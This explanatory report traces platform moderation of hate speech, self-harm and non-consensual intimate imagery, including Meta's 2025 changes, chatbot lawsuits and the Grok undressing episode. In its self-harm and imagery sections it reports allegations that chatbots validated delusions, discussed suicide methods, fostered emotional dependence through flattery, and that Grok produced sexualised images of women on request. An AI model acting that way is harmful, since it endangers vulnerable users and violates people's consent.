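Under Elon Musk, who later renamed it X, Twitter rewrote its hateful conduct policy in February 2023. The new version covered only direct attacks on people and no longer mentioned incitement or wishes of harm. Twitter had moved both to its violent speech policy, so much of the apparent cut was a reorganization. In April, Twitter did narrow its rules by deleting its ban on deliberately calling transgender people by their former names or the wrong pronouns. It did not announce the deletion, which the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD brought to public attention ten days later.

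Musk also fired the company's moderation teams, as Christopher recounts. This may have mattered more than the edits, because Twitter's enforcement had never closely matched its written rules. For example, Mchangama and colleagues found a ban on fearful stereotypes in the archived policy of October 2018, but Twitter later reported that it had begun to enforce such a ban in September 2020. Twitter gave this as one reason why the number of accounts it acted on for hateful conduct rose by 77% in half a year.

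YouTube loosened its enforcement in 2025. It encouraged moderators to leave up some videos that might break its rules, and raised the limit on offensive content from a quarter of a video to half.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta changed both its hate speech rule and its enforcement. It renamed the policy "hateful conduct" and permitted the allegations of mental illness. It also allowed users to argue that women should not hold certain military, police or teaching jobs, and to argue the same about gay people on religious grounds. It deleted lines that had forbidden users to compare women to household objects or call transgender people "it". Slurs based on protected characteristics remained banned.

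Meta also stopped searching automatically for many violations. It kept automatic searches mainly for severe ones, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and otherwise waited for users to report a post. According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*, the cutback covered hateful conduct, bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in the same announcement.

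Meta said it made the change because it had been over-enforcing its rules. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Meta had been limiting legitimate political debate and "censoring too much trivial content". Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reported that Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, gave a similar account to Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion in July 2026. Good said that Meta wanted users to be able to say what people were already saying in Congress and on the news. He added that after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Jewish users had told him that Meta was removing their posts against antisemitism.

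Critics suspect other motives. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), an AFP report, says many people saw the end of fact-checking as an attempt to appease Donald Trump, who took office less than two weeks after the announcement. Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a US government board on disinformation, argues that abusive posts keep users scrolling and that moderation costs money. The explanations are compatible, since Meta had been making mistakes for years and the election gave it a reason to act on them when it did. Zuckerberg himself described Trump's victory as a "cultural tipping point".

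Objectors mainly argue that hateful posts also reduce speech, because the people they target leave or keep quiet. Facebook had justified its own rule the same way, writing that people "connect more freely when they don't feel attacked". UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD surveyed about 7,000 users in 2025 and called for an independent assessment of the changes. In UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, GLAAD's Leanna Garfield called the consequences for LGBTQ people "immediate" and "devastating". Meta had reported in May that the changes had little impact. The groups replied that Meta's report did not reflect users' experiences of targeted hate, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

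Critics also doubt that user reports can replace automatic searches. According to The Jerusalem Post, when researchers from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that fights antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist content on Instagram, the platform left 93% of it online. The ADL chose what to report and judged it by its own reading of the rules, so the figure does not measure Instagram's general error rate. But if it is even roughly right, many users who report a post will see it stay online.

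Meta acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. When the commissioner, Virginia Bell, asked Good for a plausible explanation, he answered, "I truly don't know." The narrower rule, the end of many automatic searches and fewer mistakes would each lower the number, but Meta has not published a breakdown.

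Meta reported in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because this figure covers every policy area at once, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fewer mistakes. Meta was also counting hundreds of billions of items, so 0.1% could still be more than 100 million mistakes.

### Eight million comments to members of Congress

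The largest outside test of the change was *Safety Off*, a June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation. The CCDH chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and the six months after the January announcement.

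CCDH then used OpenAI's language models to look for comments that likely violated Meta's current policies in the three areas where Meta had cut enforcement, according to the WIRED article *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. By using Meta's definitions, CCDH avoided an objection that Meta had raised to an earlier report. In 2025 the ADL had applied its own antisemitism classifier to 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. Meta replied that its old rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples in the ADL's report, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency.

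CCDH's headline finding was that abusive comments had more than tripled, from about 24,000 to 78,000. Total comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The rates in the last two columns are the number of abusive comments divided by total comments.

| Kind of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Per 1,000 comments, before | Per 1,000 comments, after |
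|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 10.9 | 13.9 |

Even if the overall rate had stayed the same, growth in the number of comments would have raised the total from 24,000 to about 61,000. As a share of comments, bullying did not become more common, but hateful comments and threats each rose by roughly 70%. That is a large increase, though much smaller than the fourfold one in the headlines. Politicians still have four times as many threats to deal with.

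The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that the models were about 79% accurate. This figure probably describes the flagged comments, or a sample with many abusive comments, because models that misclassified a fifth of all comments could hardly have flagged only about 1% of them. If 79% of the flagged comments were abusive, the totals would be nearer 19,000 and 62,000, and their ratio would be the same. The comparison would be misleading only if the models made more mistakes in one period than in the other, for instance because they misclassified comments that used new slang or discussed new political topics.

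### How can Meta's figures and CCDH's both be right?

Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not address a report it had not seen before publication. WIRED had sent Meta the abusive comments quoted in the report. Meta did not discuss them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before the report came out.

Prevalence is a share of all views on the service, while CCDH counted comments on a hundred pages. If people saw each of the 23,000 additional hateful comments a thousand times, that would add 23 million views in six months. Facebook has nearly three billion monthly users. If each of them saw only 100 items a month, the additional views would raise prevalence by about 0.001 percentage points. Meta rounds prevalence to the nearest 0.01, so the increase would not show in the published figure. Meta's reply also addressed only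 hateful conduct, not threats or bullying.

Prevalence held steady even though Meta was removing millions fewer hateful items each quarter, and posts that stay up can keep collecting views. Most of the items that Meta no longer removed must therefore have had few views or not counted as violations under the new rule. Low view counts would be consistent with CCDH's finding, since a threat in a comment thread may have few readers besides the politician's staff.

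### Why the study cannot isolate a cause

CCDH attributes the rise to Meta's cut in enforcement, noting that the two coincided. Ynetnews reported that Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The link is plausible, but several other things changed in the same weeks.

The narrower rule is the least likely direct cause. The models applied Meta's current policies to both periods, so comments that Meta had newly allowed should not have counted in either. The rule could still have had an indirect effect if users heard that Meta was relaxing its standards and felt freer to break the ones that remained. Meta announced the narrower rule and the lighter enforcement on the same day, so it is impossible to tell from the comments which change users were responding to.

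Separately from the new rule and the cut in enforcement, Meta began recommending more political content after years of limiting it. This probably explains part of the jump in the number of comments, and it may have brought in strangers who were more hostile than a politician's regular followers.

The political climate also changed. The first period included a presidential election and the second included the opening months of a new administration, and the Capitol Police had been recording historically high levels of threats against members of Congress. Anger can rise quickly without a new moderation policy. Christopher reported that CCDH later found a fivefold rise in violent threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X before the November 2026 midterms, years after Musk's main cuts.

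For comparison, the researchers could have followed the same politicians on a platform that did not change its policies that January, to see whether abuse rose there too. Weekly counts would show whether the rise began abruptly after the announcement or had started earlier.

Even then, the researchers could not tell whether people wrote more abuse or Meta deleted less of it, because they could collect only comments that were still online. Meta could answer that question by publishing how many comments it removed from these hundred pages in each period.

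## How did self-harm rules reach chatbot conversations?

With self-harm, unlike hate speech, the person who writes a post is often the one in danger, and deleting the post may cut them off from help. Since 2012, platforms have therefore tried to distinguish posts that promote self-harm from posts in which someone discloses it. They designed this distinction for people addressing an audience, and it fits private chatbot conversations badly because no one else is reading and any encouragement comes from the chatbot.

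### The rules of 2012

Pro-eating-disorder communities present anorexia or bulimia as a way of life rather than an illness. In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer described "thinspiration" blogs on Tumblr, where users shared pictures of very thin bodies as encouragement. HuffPost noted that Tumblr's policy had not specifically addressed such blogs until then.

On February 23, 2012, Tumblr announced a ban on content that urged readers to injure themselves, embrace an eating disorder or end their lives instead of seeking treatment. The Next Web's *Tumblr bans self-harm blogs that glorify anorexia, bulimia and self-mutilation* (2012) reprinted the company's examples, which allowed jokes about starving yourself after Thanksgiving but not recommendations of self-starvation techniques. Tumblr also planned to show helpline details to anyone who searched for terms such as "anorexia".

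Users asked how Tumblr would treat people who blogged about their own self-harm. Tumblr answered on March 1 that it would not act against blogs "documenting the experiences" of people with such conditions, according to The Bottom Line's *Tumblr Censors Self-Harm Blogs*. Tumblr's support staff would judge each blog separately and, The Daily Dot reported, knew this would be difficult.

Instagram followed in April, eleven days after Facebook announced that it was buying the company. The press had already named Instagram as the next likely target of criticism, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*. Instagram said it would disable, without warning, any account that urged users to embrace an eating disorder or harm themselves. It exempted posts meant to raise awareness, offer support or help recovery, and made hashtags such as "proanorexia"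 unsearchable, according to The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012).

Pinterest had announced similar plans by May. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, points out that none of the three companies clearly defined "promote", "glorify" or "encourage". Whether a post does any of these depends on the poster's intent, but a moderator sees only the post. Pinterest published a picture of a woman's body that it considered acceptable because the caption was about nutrition and fitness. Without the caption, it could have served as thinspiration. Many accounts also mix posts about recovery with posts that treat the illness as an achievement, so moderators can't reliably determine intent from the whole account either.

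### How users got round the hashtag bans

Platforms concentrated on hashtags because users supplied them as labels, while software could not reliably tell what a picture meant. But users could also change the labels. Stevie Chancellor and her colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts on Instagram from 2011 to 2014. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that people largely stopped using the banned tags but created hundreds of variants of 17 moderated terms, such as "thynspiration", including 107 variants of "thighgap" alone. Posts under the new tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the originals, and more often discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts.

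The bans may not have made anyone's behaviour worse. The most committed users were probably the most likely to invent new spellings, so the group using the new tags would have been more extreme and active anyway.

Many users did not use hashtags. Gerrard found accounts by searching for usernames and profile descriptions, which Instagram had not blocked, and by following topics on Tumblr. Only 561 of the 1,612 Instagram posts and 218 of the 1,000 Tumblr posts she examined had hashtags. Because she picked accounts that could be found in these ways, the proportions may not hold for the whole community. She also showed that the platforms' recommendations could undermine their search warnings. When she followed "bulimia" on Tumblr, the site displayed a helpline message and, beneath it, "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard."

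Coded tags later spread to TikTok. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Bickham, Kazemi-Nia et al., 2024) found them alongside mainstream tags, so a person searching for an ordinary term could come across them by accident. A coded tag is weak evidence that a post promotes harm, though. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos under various tags, including one that uses the singer Ed Sheeran's name. Most of the summaries were about recovery and mental health awareness. Some users may have worded their descriptions to get past moderators, but others probably disguised their tags because they feared platforms would remove posts about recovery too.

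Users can also communicate in code through pictures and sounds. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) gives the example of images of deer and fawns, which some users post to romanticise frailty. A text-only classifier will miss this, and a classifier trained on images from one year may miss those that users adopt the next.

None of this research measured whether the bans reduced how many people came across such material, which was arguably the bans' main purpose. The closest evidence is a count described in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happened to ‘Self-Harm Blogs’ After Tumblr Banned Them?* Researchers found 559 blogs with pro-eating-disorder content in 2010 and 593 in 2012, after Tumblr's ban. The number might have grown much faster without the ban, and the count doesn't show how many readers the blogs had.

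### Facebook searches for people at risk

Facebook treated suicidal posts mainly as calls for help. From 2011 it worked with Samaritans, a British helpline charity, on a way for users to report that a friend might need support. In March 2017 it began a limited US test of software that looked for suicidal posts no one had yet reported (Facebook, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*, 2017).

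Facebook's engineers had started with a list of phrases associated with suicide, but this failed because people also say they want to kill themselves over homework (Facebook, 2018). They then trained a classifier on posts that friends had reported and reviewers had judged. It split each post into short chunks and gave more weight to those that appeared more often in posts reviewers had considered suicidal. A second classifier did the same for comments. Another model combined the two scores with details such as the time of day, and sent high-scoring posts to a trained reviewer. Comments were especially informative because friends of people in imminent danger tended to write things like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew offers such as "Call anytime".

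A high score led to a review rather than removal. If the reviewer agreed that the person might be at risk, Facebook showed them sources of support and, in urgent cases, contacted local authorities. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen (2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks (visits by emergency workers) in one month, but did not say how many of the people visited had been in danger. Facebook was extending the software beyond the US but not to the EU, where Instagram later said there were "important legal considerations".

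When Facebook expanded its reporting menu in 2016, before it had automated anything, experts were already warning about privacy, according to KFF Health News' *Experts Caution About Big Brother Vibes As Facebook Rolls Out Suicide-Prevention Tools*.

### Molly Russell and the ban on images

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her parents later said she had followed several accounts about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In early 2019 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, warned technology companies that he would use the law if they did not protect young users. Fortune (2019) noted that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised changes only after that warning.

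On February 7, 2019, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm, even when the person posting them was admitting to a struggle. Mosseri (2019) explained in *Changes We’re Making to Do More* that the company had allowed such admissions because experts said they helped people find support. The experts still thought so, but now advised that graphic images could unintentionally promote self-harm. Instagram continued to allow non-graphic images, such as those of healed scars, but stopped recommending them or showing them in search.

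Moderators could now judge graphic images by what they showed and no longer had to guess whether someone was promoting self-harm or disclosing it. Dave Willner had advised a similar approach when he wrote Facebook's early rules. But this meant Instagram would now remove some posts in which people were asking for help.

In October 2019, Instagram extended the ban to graphic drawings, memes and scenes from films or comics, and to pictures of associated materials or methods. In *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* (2019), Mosseri said the company had acted on more than 834,000 items in the three months after the February change, twice as many as before. He said it had found 77% of them before a user reported them. These actions included blurring items or showing them to fewer people. The increase could reflect the wider rule, the new detection software or both.

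Text could still be ambiguous. Researchers at the University of Otago reviewed earlier studies of self-harm posts on Instagram and reported that communities had formed around vague hashtags, which changed faster than moderators could track.

The inquest in September 2022 heard that 2,100 of the 16,300 Instagram posts Molly had saved, shared or liked in her last months concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to the campaign group Good Law Project. A Meta executive said that posts the family believed encouraged self-harm or suicide had been safe for Molly to see. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reported that a Pinterest executive admitted his site had been "not safe".

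The coroner, Andrew Walker, attributed Molly Russell's death to self-harm while she was depressed and experiencing "the negative effects of online content". He found that the content had contributed "in a more than minimal way", CYP Now's *Molly Russell* reported. An inquest establishes how someone died, not who is legally liable. In October Walker sent a report to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government, recommending that the government consider an independent regulator, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

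### When the speaker is the product

The rules of 2012 and 2019 governed people who posted for others to see. A chatbot's replies are written by the company's own software, usually for one reader. If a reply encourages self-harm, the company can't solve the problem by disabling a user's account. It also has no comments from worried friends to help it judge how serious a conversation is. Refusing to discuss self-harm at all, though simple, would turn away the people whom platforms had tried to help by allowing them to disclose it.

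The first widely reported lawsuit concerned Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or famous characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and had not directed him toward help when he wrote about suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

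In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court response that November, arguing among other things that he had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. That argument applies the rule to the user, as Tumblr did in 2012, while his parents' case concerns what ChatGPT wrote to him.

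Other suits concern delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, and another alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A self-harm classifier could easily miss a conversation in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a delusional user who never mentions suicide.

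On October 27, 2025, OpenAI said it would add "emotional reliance" and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies" to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. For non-suicidal emergencies, the company began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and their symptoms are intense. It reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

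Unlike the categories that platforms had written, these give no grounds for punishing users, because nobody breaks a rule by having a delusion or becoming attached to a chatbot. OpenAI instead wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, to how the model should and should not reply. It also revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to make clearer that the models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress and should respect users' real-world relationships.

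### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI published estimates for all three concerns. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the company's figure of about 800 million weekly users. The last two columns show how often replies met OpenAI's standard in its own automated tests, for the version of GPT-5 released that August and for the October update.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Replies meeting the standard, August | October |
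|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The figure for messages about suicide also includes implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

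To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined the signs in its taxonomies and looked for them in real conversations. As with hateful posts, the signs are so rare that small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Counting the flags would then give a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates might change materially.

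The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any users' suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms, since any group of hundreds of millions of people will include many who have them. OpenAI did not give rates from earlier months, which would have helped to show whether such conversations were becoming more common.

The test results are better evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI chose more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each concern, so the 9% failure rate on suicide does not apply to ordinary conversations about it. The company estimated that replies falling short of its standard in real traffic had dropped by 65% for suicide and for psychosis and mania, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from an older one, GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of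 the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion even among experts.

### Minors, trusted contacts and the police

Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a different version. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the company predicts users' ages and applies teen settings by default to those it takes for teenagers. These settings add protections against harmful topics and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards and parental controls. Because all of these protections depend on the age prediction, an error gives a teenager the adult version or an adult the more limited one.

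Companies can also alert someone outside the conversation. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes police referrals from alerts to a guardian, a crisis service or a contact chosen by the user. Alerts mainly lead to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into evidence against the user.

Two cases involving violence towards others show the risks of reporting users to the authorities and of not reporting them. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. That September a Florida woman told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and staff reviewed them and told the authorities.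 The woman was arrested for making written threats.

Cheon and colleagues object to routine referral because people confide in chatbots and do not intend others to read their messages. A company that passes on such messages may expose someone to a criminal investigation merely for voicing a dangerous thought. For suicide, they also cite earlier research on social media, which warned that automated detection could lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in chatbots, though this is harder to measure.

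The case for referral draws on the duties of therapists. Under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling, a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues would allow referral only if the harm is serious, the judgement is based on facts or good faith, there is normally an identifiable target, and a human reviews each case. They compared 27 public documents from six American AI companies with these criteria and found that no company had disclosed its specific thresholds for referral or whether it would tell the user afterwards. The companies may have careful internal rules, but users can't see them.

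The threshold for referring users matters because of how many are involved. If OpenAI referred just 1% of the users it estimates show signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would make 12,000 referrals a week. By comparison, Facebook's software had led to about 100 wellness checks in a month.

### What have the courts decided?

By December 2026, judges had made several rulings in the ChatGPT cases, mostly procedural. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that a group of lawsuits be coordinated, including those over the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams. The group included 13 lawsuits according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge allowed a separate suit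 over the Soelberg case to continue.

The same month, another San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May. The man's former girlfriend claimed that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether ChatGPT had caused the harm.

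Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by December 1. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to show a defect but not carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that OpenAI made defective design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

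One of the newer lawsuits shows how hard it can be to categorise an alleged harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted and, after the boy had expressed suicidal thoughts, romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. Discussing Seneca's death is ordinary in a philosophy lesson. If the allegations are right, the earlier messages made it dangerous here, and a guard model that checked each reply separately could have passed most of ChatGPT's replies.

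State governments have mainly argued that OpenAI misled the public. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT has promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. This approach depends less on whether ChatGPT is a product, because much of it rests on what OpenAI told parents and other customers.

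OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users are children. Those two complaints conflict, since a company usually needs to know more about its users to judge their ages more accurately.

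## How did non-consensual intimate imagery become its own category?

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a person, including synthetic ones, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. A moderator can't tell from a nude photograph alone whether the person in it agreed to its publication. The large platforms had no separate rule against NCII until 2015, so victims had to complain under rules on nudity, privacy or copyright.

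### What victims had to prove before 2015

Victims could most easily complain that a picture contained nudity. Facebook removed almost all nudity, so a victim did not have to show who was in the picture or whether she had consented. But Facebook's rule did not cover a humiliating picture of someone in underwear, and complaining about nudity did not help on Reddit, Twitter or Tumblr, which allowed pornography.

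Twitter forbade users to post other people's private information and gave examples such as credit card numbers and home addresses. A victim who reported an intimate photograph under this rule had to show that she was the person in it and persuade Twitter that a photograph counted as private information, even if she had once sent it to the person who posted it.

Many victims therefore turned to copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a US website avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The person complaining must identify the work, say where it appears, sign the notice, and declare under penalty of perjury that they act for the copyright owner. The owner is normally whoever took the picture, so victims could usually use the law only for images they had taken themselves, not for those a partner had filmed.

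In late August 2014, stolen nude photographs of Jennifer Lawrence and other celebrities spread through a Reddit community that users had created to share them. Reddit had no rule against the pictures, and it too acted on copyright notices at first. It closed the community about a week later.

### The rules of 2015

In February 2015 Reddit announced that it would remove nude or sexual images of people who had not given permission. In March Twitter banned intimate photos and videos taken or distributed without the subject's consent, and Facebook added a line to its rules about images shared in revenge. In June Google agreed to remove such images from its search results on request, as it already did with bank account numbers. The pictures stayed on the sites that hosted them, but a Google search for the victim's name would no longer lead to them.

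Reddit said its users had largely accepted the new rule. *Hate speech, Censorship, and Freedom of Speech* (Wickham and Öhman, 2022) quotes a company post from that July, which explained that there had been "a very clear line of what was unacceptable".

Reddit's moderators could not tell the unlawful pictures from the site's many lawful pornographic ones just by looking at them. Someone had to tell Reddit who was in the picture and that she objected. Because the companies made consent the test, they relied mainly on the victim for evidence, and she had to find the picture before she could report it.

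### Matching a picture that the victim keeps to herself

Facebook began to save hashes, or digital fingerprints, of intimate images in April 2017. Once a moderator had confirmed a report, the company used the hash to block new uploads of the same picture on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger.

That November, in a pilot in Australia, Facebook let people block a picture before anyone had posted it. Someone who feared that an ex-partner would publish a photograph could fill in a form with the country's eSafety Commissioner and send the photograph to herself on Messenger. A trained Facebook employee then looked at it and created the hash. This check prevented people from blocking any picture they chose, but many commentators were appalled that Facebook was asking victims to send it their nude photographs.

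StopNCII, which a British charity helpline launched with Meta in December 2021, doesn't require victims to send their pictures to a company. A victim selects the picture on StopNCII's website, and her phone computes a hash of it. Only the hash leaves the phone. StopNCII passes it to the participating companies, which were Facebook and Instagram at first and later included TikTok and Reddit. Their employees don't see the picture unless someone posts it. If an upload matches the hash, the company checks the upload against its own rules and decides whether to remove it.

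The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives US companies' reports of child sexual exploitation, runs a similar service called Take It Down for images taken before a person turned 18. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 130,000 submissions that year, covering over 273,000 images and videos. Companies join both services voluntarily, and those that don't join do not receive the hashes of victims' images.

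StopNCII fingerprints photographs with PDQ, which reduces each picture to 256 ones and zeros. Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality changes perhaps ten of those digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 128. A platform that accepts up to 31 differences as a match will therefore catch the resized copy and almost never confuse it with another picture.

This precision also makes the method fail on new images. A second photograph of the same person, taken in the same room on the same evening, may differ from the first in as many digits as a picture of a car would. The victim can't submit a photograph she doesn't have, such as one from a hidden camera. She also can't submit a synthetic image before someone generates it, and she often first sees it when it is already online. She can then block that file, but anyone with the same software can produce another in seconds.

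### Deepfakes and the bans of 2018

In late 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. A Reddit community of the same name had about 90,000 subscribers by February 2018. Twitter, Pornhub and Reddit banned such videos that month. In September, Google added "involuntary synthetic pornographic imagery" to the material people could ask it to remove from search results.

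The older rules fitted face-swapped pornographic videos poorly. The copyright belonged mostly to the company that had made the original pornography, so the celebrity whose face was added could not rely on it. A privacy complaint was awkward because the video disclosed nothing true about her. It was unclear whether even the 2015 rules applied, since nobody had taken an intimate picture of her. To clear this up, Reddit rewrote its rule to cover "depictions that have been faked".

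The rewrite also established that the harm lies in sexualising someone without their consent. Reddit and the other platforms removed the videos even when posters openly called them fakes. If the only harm were exposing a secret or deceiving viewers, labelling the videos as fake would have been enough.

### Nudify apps and their advertisements

The face-swapping software of 2018 needed many pictures of its target, so celebrities were the easiest victims. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, needed only one photograph of a clothed woman. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but others built similar "nudify" apps. NCMEC now tracks cases across the United States in which children use these apps on classmates.

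Platforms that banned faked nudes could still host advertisements for the software used to make them, and those advertisements often showed nothing that broke a nudity rule. Meta reported that it removed over 344,000 advertisements for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. It also sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies.

That is about 3,700 advertisements a day, which suggests that the apps' makers were trying hard to reach Meta's users. It does not show how well Meta was stopping them, because Meta did not say how many people saw the advertisements before it removed them, or how many it missed. In the same report, Meta did give a proactive rate of 92% for scam advertisements. The count may also include many copies of a few advertisements, since an advertiser whose first attempt fails can upload it again with small changes. A rise in the next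 report could therefore mean better detection, more advertisers or more persistent ones.

### Grok, December 2025 to October 2026

Nudify apps were mostly obscure until late December 2025, when X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly on X.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1, according to Computer Weekly. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed women. The 53% probably includes some people who had asked for pictures of themselves, and a bikini picture is not illegal everywhere. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than two a second, according to The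 Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Each image was a new file, so no hash bank could have already contained it.

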